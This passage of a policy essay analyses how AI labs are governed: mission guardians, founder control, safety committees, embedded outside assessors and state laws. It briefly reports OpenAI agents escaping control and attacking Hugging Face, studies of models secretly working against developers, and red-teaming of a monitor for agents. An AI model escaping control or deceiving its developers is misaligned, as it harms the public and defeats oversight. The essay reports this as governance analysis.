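The same facts support van den Hoek's view that the directors were too weak. She argues that a veto is worth little unless its holder can enforce it. The board had a say over the trademark, but Unilever owned the company and transferred the Israeli rights anyway. She thought the directors' control over their own succession had protected the mission far better than their veto. Fried and Reiter call these directors "fully insulated" from investors, but that insulation ended less than a year after van den Hoek published, when Magnum's new bylaws emptied the board.

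The harm to the mission is also less clear than the harm to Unilever. If Unilever could have dismissed the directors in 2021, Zinger, who had been selling ice cream in Israel for over 30 years, would presumably have kept his licence and gone on selling. So a removal right would have spared Unilever the crisis without bringing the directors any closer to their goal. The directors lost the chance to let the licence expire, but Unilever had shown that it would not allow that.

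Fried and Reiter concede that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. Cohen seems to see the mission that way. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, Wells-Spackman (2026) quotes him saying the dispute is about "whether it will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". If taking stands is part of the mission, the directors served that part, even if they defeated the rest.

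There is also disagreement about whether the board's mandate covered Israel. Fried and Reiter say it did not, because the historical mission concerned matters like sustainability and philanthropy and is described as nonpartisan in the company's articles. But the mission statement that van den Hoek reproduces also includes a promise to "seek and support nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice". Unilever itself at first said it had always recognised the board's right to make decisions about the social mission. The directors probably did not exceed a clear mandate, because the one they had was vague and nobody in 2000 foresaw how later directors would read it. This supports Fried and Reiter's more general worry about open-ended missions, and OpenAI's mission is even vaguer.

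### How much did the guardians cost?

Unilever's losses had several causes. It published disappointing results around the time of the announcement, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in its shares attributed it to rising commodity prices. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That period includes Unilever's failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK, which angered investors. A headline that Fried and Reiter cite links Jope's departure to that "debacle" and to Peltz's arrival. Neither estimate separates the effect of the boycott from other causes.

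They also don't measure the value of anything the guardians did for Unilever. Jostein Solheim, a former Unilever executive who ran Ben & Jerry's after the sale, thought moving away from social justice would have undermined the value of the acquisition. If he was right, the independent board may have protected something Unilever had paid for, at least until 2021, though nobody can say what the brand would have been worth without the board.

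Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He does not say which dispute, or for which side. The paper also relies heavily on Unilever's court filings for its account of events. Both are reasons to be careful with the paper's judgements about what caused the losses and whether the directors exceeded their role, though neither refutes its argument.

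### Can three companies settle the question?

Fried and Reiter's other example of double trouble is the firing of Sam Altman in 2023. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster but suffered no lasting loss. By March 2026 the company was worth about ten times its valuation in the share sale that the firing interrupted.

The argument that the directors harmed their mission depends on why they acted. Fried and Reiter point out that Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later founded competing companies. They conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe. But WilmerHale found that the directors had not fired Altman over safety concerns, and Fried and Reiter accept that they may simply have disliked him. They cite *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 article by the law professors Cathy Hwang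 and Dorothy Lund, which describes tensions between Altman and several directors. If the directors fired him because they could not trust him, a board elected by investors might have done the same, though probably with more warning to Microsoft. The researchers might have left anyway.

That leaves one clear failure for investors, one near miss, and Anthropic, which Fried told Gioino hasn't been tested yet. Three companies are too few to show how often guardians go wrong, and Fried and Reiter do not claim they always will.

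Fried and Reiter's stronger argument is that the risk to OpenAI's investors is likely to grow as people not yet known take over the present directors' powers. They doubt that the present directors will endanger investors soon. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors who joined the board in 2000 had served quietly on the old one, and their successors fought Unilever.

### Why they exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk

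Including the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk would make the sample larger and make guardians look better. Self-appointed people control both companies.

A charitable trust that supports a school holds roughly 80% of the votes at Hershey and chooses every director. The trustees choose their own successors, as the directors of OpenAI's Foundation do. But the school needs Hershey's profits, so the trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who gave profits away. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, whose directors must put stockholders first.

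The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the drug company. The foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to fund medical research, hospital work and other good causes. Fried and Reiter think keeping control is enough to provide the stable base, because it deters takeovers. Everything else the foundation does depends on receiving money from the company for decades.

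Neither mission normally requires the company to turn down a profitable product, but OpenAI's might. If this account is right, self-appointment is dangerous only when the guardians' duty conflicts with what investors want.

The contrast is slightly overstated. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the Hershey trustees' interests do not always match those of other stockholders. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's Foundation, like the other two, gains when the business does well, which makes its directors less likely to ruin investors but more likely to neglect the mission.

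### The opposite worry

Most writers on the labs expect the people who guard the mission to yield to financial pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts Hart and Zingales's model, in which boards abandon social aims to keep stockholders from replacing them. The labs tried to prevent this by limiting stockholders' power. But they also paid employees and suppliers in equity, because start-ups have little else to pay with. This created what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", who have a large share in future profits and also supply something the company cannot do without.

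Ordinary employees have some reason to dislike risk because they lose their jobs if the company fails, but AI researchers can find another job quickly, and their equity can become very valuable. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so an employee's stake could nearly triple. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI could barely function if Microsoft, which also held equity, cut off its computing power. On this view, the stockholders whose power the labs took away had little leverage compared with the employees and partners who received equity.

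The law professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023, two weeks after Altman's return. He wrote that because the labs need so much outside money, even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". He thought governments should control catastrophic risks from AI with extraordinary measures like those they use against nuclear proliferation. In *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, which Fried and Reiter also quote, Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir argue that directors appointed for the public's benefit usually have no stockholders or money behind them, so their influence is "largely symbolic".

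The labs' record so far fits this view better than Fried and Reiter's. OpenAI's directors defied the business once and gave in within five days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the Trust did not publicly object. No guardian at either company has imposed a large and lasting loss on investors. But it is hard to tell drift from honest agreement, because directors who think a model is safe behave like directors who have given in. The phrase "largely symbolic" is also too strong if Zico Kolter's testimony about delaying models is accurate.

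Both worries can be right, depending on how much the guardians need other people's cooperation. The Ben & Jerry's directors could do a lot of damage with an announcement and a lawsuit, neither of which required the staff's support. OpenAI's directors, however, needed the staff to keep coming to work. A lab's guardians will usually be in OpenAI's position, because they can halt a release but can't make the researchers who wanted it stay.

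*Amoral Drift* also considers whether a company could reward people for pursuing the mission. It could give employees and executives more shares if it met safety goals over three years, and fewer if it did not. But the chapter argues that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it gets power over everyone's pay, and that some dangers may not appear until long after the three years end. The company could instead pay people in cash rather than equity and borrow money that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would want to lend on those terms. Fried and Reiter's claim that nobody can reward guardians for serving the mission therefore holds up fairly well.

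### What a removal right would do

Fried and Reiter see a removal right mainly as a threat. Fried told Gioino that guardians could use their power to push things in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". He and Reiter expect that if humanity were in danger, few investors would object to the guardians' caution, and those who did might fear public criticism or government intervention.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because investors would first have to believe that the danger was real. Suppose the guardians want to delay a model because of test results that experts interpret differently. The delay would cost $5 billion this year, and the harm might never happen. If investors found the evidence convincing, directors they had elected would probably delay the model too. Guardians make a difference only when they are more worried than investors are, and a removal right discourages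 them from acting in those cases. Sometimes the guardians will be wrong and investors will be right to stop them, but the power to remove guardians doesn't help investors identify those cases.

If amoral drift is the greater danger, a removal right makes it worse by adding stockholders to the employees and suppliers who already push for profit. The right would also have made little difference at OpenAI in 2023, when people without a vote got most of the directors out anyway.

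Fried and Reiter also reply that guardians at one or two labs do little good, because if a cautious lab abandons a profitable project, a less cautious one will take it up. This is a serious objection to relying on guardians, but it applies whether or not investors can remove them.

### Choosing the threshold

A removal right can require anything from a bare majority to near unanimity. If a bare majority is enough, guardians keep their seats only while investors approve of them, and the company is governed much like an ordinary one. A very high threshold can make the right unusable in practice. For example, if removal takes 85% of all votes and people who never vote own 20% of the shares, the guardians stay even if every other investor wants them gone.

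The effect of a threshold between these extremes depends on who owns the shares. Three large funds that together own 70% of a private company can quickly agree on a two-thirds vote. After a stock market listing, the same two thirds might be spread over a million accounts. A threshold that made guardians timid before the listing could then make them almost impossible to remove, even with the same charter.

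The Ben & Jerry's case doesn't show how large a majority investors should need to remove the directors who guard the mission. Unilever owned every share, so any removal right would have let it dismiss those directors whenever it liked, whatever the required majority. The board that sold the company had insisted on independent directors as a condition of the sale, and is very unlikely to have accepted such a right.

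The rules for removal also have to specify what happens afterward. Outside stockholders at OpenAI can remove a few directors but can't choose their replacements, so they can punish a director but can't change the board's policy. Anthropic's failsafe goes further because it can end the Trust's powers altogether.

Fried and Reiter noted that if Anthropic's founders were willing to sacrifice returns, other investors might find it difficult or even impossible to remove the guardians. They expected further share sales to reduce this obstacle. Instead, the listing gave the founders extra votes, and if those votes count towards the failsafe, other investors can remove the guardians only with the founders' agreement.

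A founders' veto of this kind protects the trustees from outside investors who want more profit, but only while the founders support the trustees. The trustees' main job is to choose directors who will supervise the company's managers, including the chief executive, who is one of the founders.

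## Which other governance models are in use or proposed?

Most other labs have no body charged with protecting the company's mission. A founder or a parent company controls the board, and investors knew that when they bought their shares.

### Founder control at SpaceX

Elon Musk set up xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024. In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social media company. Fan and Nguyen thought it unclear whether that deal served the stockholders of both companies, because Musk was on both sides of it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. In June SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares to the public at $135 each, or about $75 billion in total, according to its *Investor Updates* (2026).

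According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), those buyers got Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. Musk owns most of the Class B stock. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of all votes after the offering at about 82.4%, so he can choose the other three directors too.

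At SpaceX, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Elon Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. The other seven directors therefore can't dismiss him without his consent, even if they all agree, while he could quickly replace all of them by written consent. This is unusual because a board normally keeps the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive even where a founder controls the votes, according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

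Musk's family could inherit his control of SpaceX. The company can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his relatives and certain entities, and the shares keep their ten votes each if he passes them to family members.

Stockholders will also find it hard to sue. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws require a stockholder to own 3% of the company before she can sue the directors on its behalf. That is $30 billion of stock for every $1 trillion that SpaceX is worth. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, one share is enough. She must also prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. She gives up her right to a jury, and she cannot bring a class action unless the company agrees. SpaceX warned that courts might refuse to enforce some of these terms.

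A stockholder also can't easily propose a resolution to the other stockholders. She must have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares for six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. That has to include Musk, because all the other stockholders together have less than 18%.

One argument for giving a founder this much power is that nobody can replace Musk, so he is free of the stockholder pressure behind "amoral drift". He could delay a dangerous model for a year, whatever it cost. But he could also release one that every other director thought unsafe. Investors would have to trust his judgement in both cases, and the structure does nothing to make a founder care about safety.

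Musk's pay shows that a company can reward someone for pursuing a mission if the mission is easy to measure. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him 1 billion Class B shares, which he keeps only if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. A second award depends on market value and on building data centres beyond Earth. Neither award depends on the safety of the company's AI. Musk can already vote all of these shares, though he has not yet met the conditions for keeping them.

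The safety record is of little use in judging founder control. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts after xAI changed the chatbot's instructions. The company apologised, but no outside investor could have acted against the people responsible. However, OpenAI had guardians in 2026 when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so one bad incident is poor evidence against either structure.

### Meta and two start-ups

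Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, although he owns about an eighth of the company. Meta's directors can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he can then replace them. In 2019, about two thirds of the votes cast by outside investors supported a proposal for an independent chair, but it failed.

Those investors had more success in court, because Meta is an ordinary Delaware corporation. In July 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a derivative suit over Facebook's handling of users' data, a day after the trial began. The amount was later reported as $190 million. Under a 3% rule like SpaceX's, the plaintiffs would have needed to hold more than $50 billion of stock to sue.

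Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, who supplied most of the evidence against Sam Altman in 2023, have since founded their own labs. Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote on its board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, and that the founders' shares carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary shares. Delaware law lets a company's charter give one director extra votes. If the report is right, the other directors could not fire Murati as OpenAI's board fired Altman, even if they all agreed.

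Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, announced in 2024 that its business model would insulate its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system, so it would have no customers to please. It has not explained who could remove Sutskever, now its chief executive, if investors lost patience. A lab without revenue depends on investors for all its money, and they can refuse to provide more even if they have no votes.

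### Control by a parent company

When Google bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained the promise of an ethics board. They then spent years asking for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

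Google can replace Google DeepMind's managers at any time. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half the votes, so outside investors cannot outvote them.

The timing of DeepMind's request probably mattered. Ben & Jerry's got its independent board because its directors made it a condition of selling to Unilever. DeepMind's founders asked for most of what they wanted after Google had bought the company, when they had little to bargain with except a threat to leave.

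Google's other businesses pay for the lab's computing power, so the lab does not have to raise money from investors who might want a quick return. The lab still faces competition. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) cites Google's announcement, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

### A safety committee required by law

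Fan and Nguyen think the labs should stop inventing structures and copy one that listed companies already have, the board committee. Listed companies have committees for audit, pay and nominations. Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law so that every AI start-up's board must also have one for AI safety.

The committee would consist of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI labs and other companies. It would recommend safety rules to the full board, require periodic audits of whether managers followed them, and consult experts inside and outside the company. The National Venture Capital Association might help start-ups find candidates by publishing a list on its website.

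Under Fan and Nguyen's proposal, the committee would "review and recommend" and the full board would decide, so the committee could not stop a release itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has more power. Whoever elects the directors could also replace the committee's members. At a company like SpaceX, the founder would therefore choose the committee meant to supervise the founder's own work. At a typical start-up, venture investors would often choose it, possibly from a list kept by their trade association.

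A state's rules also apply only to companies incorporated there. If Delaware adopted the proposal, SpaceX would not have to comply, and Delaware labs could move to Texas, as SpaceX did in 2024. A federal law or a stock exchange rule would be harder to avoid, though the exchange rule would apply only to listed labs.

The evidence for the safety committee is mostly an analogy with audit committees. Fan and Nguyen point to the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, including both leaders of the team working on the control of highly capable AI, as a sign that its structure was not working. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that three more independent directors would have persuaded those researchers to stay. A safety committee would also lack the agreed standards that audit committees can use to judge whether accounts are accurate.

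Still, the proposal would give three directors a clear duty to ask about safety and the right to demand an audit. That could help at a lab whose board never discussed safety, as Blue Bell's board never discussed listeria.

### An ethics board or an internal auditor

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier had earlier considered a separate ethics board, which would work alongside the directors. They describe six jobs that such a body could do:

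- advise the directors on research priorities, partnerships and fundraising
- oversee the release of models and the publication of research
- help to assess risks, for instance by commissioning outside tests
- review how the company manages risk in general
- interpret the company's ethical principles
- receive reports from whistleblowers

An ethics board's power would depend on what the company agreed to. It could be part of the company or a separate organisation with a contract, and its decisions could be binding or advisory. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram but has no authority over which AI models Meta builds. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that an ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything. They also warn that other teams may work less carefully because they expect the ethics board to catch their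 mistakes.

Companies have found advisory councils and ethics boards easy to ignore or abolish. Google closed an advisory council on AI a week after announcing it in 2019, following protests over some of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine members resigned, which embarrassed Axon but left only two people on the board. DeepMind's internal review committee, by contrast, played a key part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But DeepMind's managers wanted the committee's advice, so the case doesn't show what happens when managers don't want it.

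Most large companies employ internal auditors, who check whether controls work in practice and report to the directors instead of to the managers they are checking. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that labs should do the same for safety. Directors work part-time and get most of their information from management. An auditor could tell them whether staff run the tests that the company's policy describes, and employees could take concerns to the auditor without going through the chief executive.

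The directors would hire and dismiss the head of audit, which would protect the auditor from management as long as the directors are independent of management. The auditor could not halt a model or overrule anyone.

This proposal fits what went wrong at OpenAI in 2023 better than the ethics board does. An auditor who routinely interviewed staff might have checked the claims in Sutskever's memo without alerting Altman. That is speculation about one case, and scandals at companies with large audit departments show that auditors miss things or fail to persuade directors. But a lab could appoint such an auditor without changing its charter or asking its investors.

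### Assessors inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers examine their work from the inside. The most extensive arrangement is Anthropic's with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and whether they are safe. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or details of how the models are built.

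Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic gives other assessors less freedom to publish. SecureBio, for example, which reviews the risk of biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

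METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report afterwards. In a review that March, METR (2026) assessed each of Anthropic's five redactions and found that one passage withheld as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and given the public little more information about the risk.

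OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman promised on 12 September that independent assessors would get "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each of which looks at a particular question. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

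| Assessor | What it examines | Further limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | It sets its own priorities, but only within the agreed scope |
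| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

The terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* make some of these limits less severe. Under them, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it affects Apollo's conclusions.

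The restrictions on talking to employees are more serious. OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

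An employee who knows that a safety test went badly would therefore have to let OpenAI find out about the conversation. She might also remember that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. All three were closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi, and they see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

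Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's details about access agree with other accounts. It also reports that the investigators had too little time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment" than people.

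Short visits can still produce useful findings. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

The assessors cannot halt a release or remove a director at either company, but they can publish facts that do not come from the chief executive. OpenAI's directors badly needed such facts in 2023. Investors can read the assessors' reports at the same time as everyone else. However, thezvi notes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI currently checks whether the company follows its own safety policies, which is what a director or an investor would most want to know.

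### Private regulators with a government licence

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving outside assessors an official role. Governments would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify the labs that met them. A lab could choose whether to take part. If it did, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the lab for damages.

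The government would oversee the private regulators and could withdraw their licences. Ball thinks these regulators could hire technical experts and revise their standards faster than a government agency can. The scheme would also give investors a reason to support safety work, because a certified lab would face fewer lawsuits. Most of the other proposals would impose a cost on investors.

That protection would take away a right to sue from people who are injured. Labs might also look for the regulator with the easiest standards. Credit rating agencies, paid by the sellers of securities, gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. A better precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. But brokers have to belong to it, so they cannot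 choose a more lenient regulator.

No government has tried Ball's scheme on frontier labs. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed something similar. The scheme's success would depend mostly on whether officials were willing to revoke the licence of a regulator that had certified a large and popular company.

### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to regulate the developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three apply mainly to large developers, which California and New York define as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

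California requires each large AI developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The state defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, but the state does not require a particular kind of board.

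California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will require a report within 72 hours and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. If nobody is hurt, as in the Hugging Face attack, the company must report it only in narrower circumstances, such as when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

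Only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, large developers must have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. It would make permanent something Anthropic and OpenAI now do by choice.

California's law also requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to pass those reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director does not go to that person. If OpenAI's directors had received such reports before 2023, they might have depended less on what Altman, Murati and Sutskever chose to tell them.

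These laws give investors very little directly. Investors can read the published frameworks, but incident reports go to state officials, and California exempts them from its public records law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Investors do benefit indirectly, because a framework that misdescribes what a company does could support a securities fraud claim, and directors who knowingly ignore these laws are more exposed to a suit for failing to oversee critical risks.

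California's first big case against an AI lab relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state called "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, the return of any profits made through misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

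Bonta is suing both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that is supposed to keep the company safe, while also enforcing the agreement under which the Foundation does so. Any penalties the Foundation has to pay will come from charitable funds.

### Can the labs govern themselves?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, called for government regulation in *The Economist* in May 2024. They had joined OpenAI's board believing that its structure might work, but concluded from their experience that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They accepted that bad rules could burden small companies and slow useful technology, and wanted officials to write the rules independently of the leading labs.

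Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had replaced them on the board, answered in the same magazine a few days later. They pointed out that WilmerHale had not found that safety concerns caused Altman's dismissal. That is a fair correction to some accounts of the episode, but it does not answer Toner and McCauley's argument that a board with full legal power could not enforce its decision, whatever its reasons.

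Regulation depends on governance inside the company. SB 53 holds labs to frameworks that they write themselves. Officials hear about an incident only after someone at the lab has recognised it, which took OpenAI a week in the Hugging Face case. Someone at OpenAI could have stopped the tests on the first day, when no state agency could, but whether they did would depend on their managers, the safety committee and the directors.

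Toner and McCauley can accept nearly all of that. They called self-governance unreliable, not useless. Their evidence came from one company, and they had a personal interest in blaming its structure, since the directors' poor preparation also helps to explain why they lost. Anthropic's agreement with METR counts against their view, because no law made Anthropic give up its veto. OpenAI's programme supports their view, because it followed a public scandal and an accord with the White House that commits the company to independent assessments, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Even so, OpenAI offered much less access than Altman had promised two months earlier, and nobody could hold him to that promise.

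## How could a board act fast and still be answerable?

OpenAI's directors told Microsoft about Sam Altman's dismissal roughly a minute before they told the public, according to an Axios report that Fortune repeated. The law did not require any warning. Several governance specialists thought the directors should have given one anyway, but the directors believed Altman would have found out and stopped them.

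### Would a warning have helped?

*OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, argues that an owner of almost half a business would normally expect its board to involve them in important developments, or at least keep them informed. Investors who are involved or informed might notice consequences that the directors have missed, prepare to keep the business running, and be less likely to revolt.

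OpenAI's directors missed important consequences. Lopatto (2026), who covered Helen Toner's testimony, reports that they had no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer. But an experienced banker could have told them that the dismissal would endanger the employees' share sale, and would have had less reason to take sides than an investor or customer. Only Microsoft could have told them how it would react, and it may not have known, since Satya Nadella's plan to hire OpenAI's staff took shape in the 24 hours after the firing.

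The argument about continuity is stronger in general than it is for OpenAI in 2023. Microsoft ran OpenAI's computers and sold products built on its models, so it could have used a day's notice to reassure customers. But OpenAI's most urgent problem was that its interim chief executive wanted Altman back, and giving Microsoft notice would not have changed her mind.

There is little evidence that advance notice prevents a revolt. Nadella complained about the surprise, but he also wanted Altman to return, and a day's notice would have given him an extra day to push for that.

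### Would a warning have done harm?

The directors' fear was about Altman, so it justifies not telling an investor only if that investor would probably have told him. Microsoft had worked closely with Altman for four years, so the directors had some reason to think it would tell him.

Confidentiality agreements offer less protection than they seem to. The National Venture Capital Association's model investors' rights agreement (NVCA, 2025) requires investors to keep a company's information secret and to use it only for monitoring their investment and making decisions about it. But they may share it with their lawyers and accountants, with a prospective buyer of their shares who accepts the same duty, and with their own partners and affiliates in the ordinary course of business. If a board told one venture fund, dozens of people could lawfully find out. A board that wanted to warn an investor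 about a dismissal would need a separate agreement naming the individuals who could know. Even then, it could sue only after the information had leaked.

Investors who are warned in advance might also trade on the news. They usually have few chances to do so in a private company, but Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares. If the directors had warned Thrive, it could have withdrawn or offered less while the sellers knew nothing about the news. This is the easiest objection to answer, because a board can postpone a share sale, and at a listed company insider trading law already restrains anyone who accepts the information.

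So some investors have a better claim to early notice than others. An investor who supplies the company's computing power has a better claim than one who supplies only money, and a close ally of the chief executive has a worse one.

It also matters whether a late warning leaves investors any remedy. Under the NVCA agreement, a company that starts to consider selling itself must begin sharing the documents with a lawyer for the investors, because they can do little once the sale is complete. When the company issues new shares, however, an optional clause lets it act first and tell its major investors up to 30 days later. Late notice works here because those investors then have 20 days to buy enough shares to restore their old percentage. Similarly, a board can lift a halt on a model later, but it cannot take back a model whose weights it has published.

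### A graded scheme

The scheme in this table is an illustration, and no law requires it. The notice each group gets depends on how urgent the decision is and whether the people in that group could obstruct it. Obstructing here means preventing a valid vote, destroying evidence or retaliating against a witness, and does not include arguing against the decision.

| Who is told | Ordinary decision, such as a new release policy | Urgent decision, such as halting a release over a newly found flaw | Decision that a warning would defeat, such as removing an executive who may be deceiving the board |
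|---|---|---|---|
| All directors | A week before, with papers | At once, with the shortest notice the bylaws allow | The notice the bylaws require, without the subject |
| Trust or foundation | A week before | The same day, before the vote if possible | One designated person, before the vote |
| Lead investors, under confidentiality | A few days before | After the vote, before the announcement | When the announcement goes out, with a call that day |
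| Regulator | Whatever the law or an agreement requires | The same day | Before the vote if it can keep the secret, otherwise straight after |
| Staff and public | When the decision is final | When the decision takes effect | The same day, with fuller reasons within a week |

Directors would be tempted to put every awkward decision in the last column. To discourage this, they could record at the time whom they had not told and give a separate reason for each person, since a good reason for not warning the chief executive may not justify not warning a trustee.

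Bank supervision shows that regulators can keep a decision secret from the public and still tell the people they need to keep the business running. American regulators close a failing bank without warning the public, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures the deposits, first approaches possible buyers under confidentiality agreements, and the branches often reopen the next business day under a new owner. The AI labs have no supervisor of that kind, and the closest equivalent is OpenAI's dealings with two attorneys general.

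The early warnings have drawbacks too. A week's notice of an ordinary decision gives investors a week to lobby against it, and each extra person who knows about a secret decision may reveal it.

### What can replace notice

When directors cannot warn people before a decision, they can make the decision easier to judge afterwards. Published advice already recommends some of the safeguards described here, such as consulting outside advisers. The time limits are illustrative.

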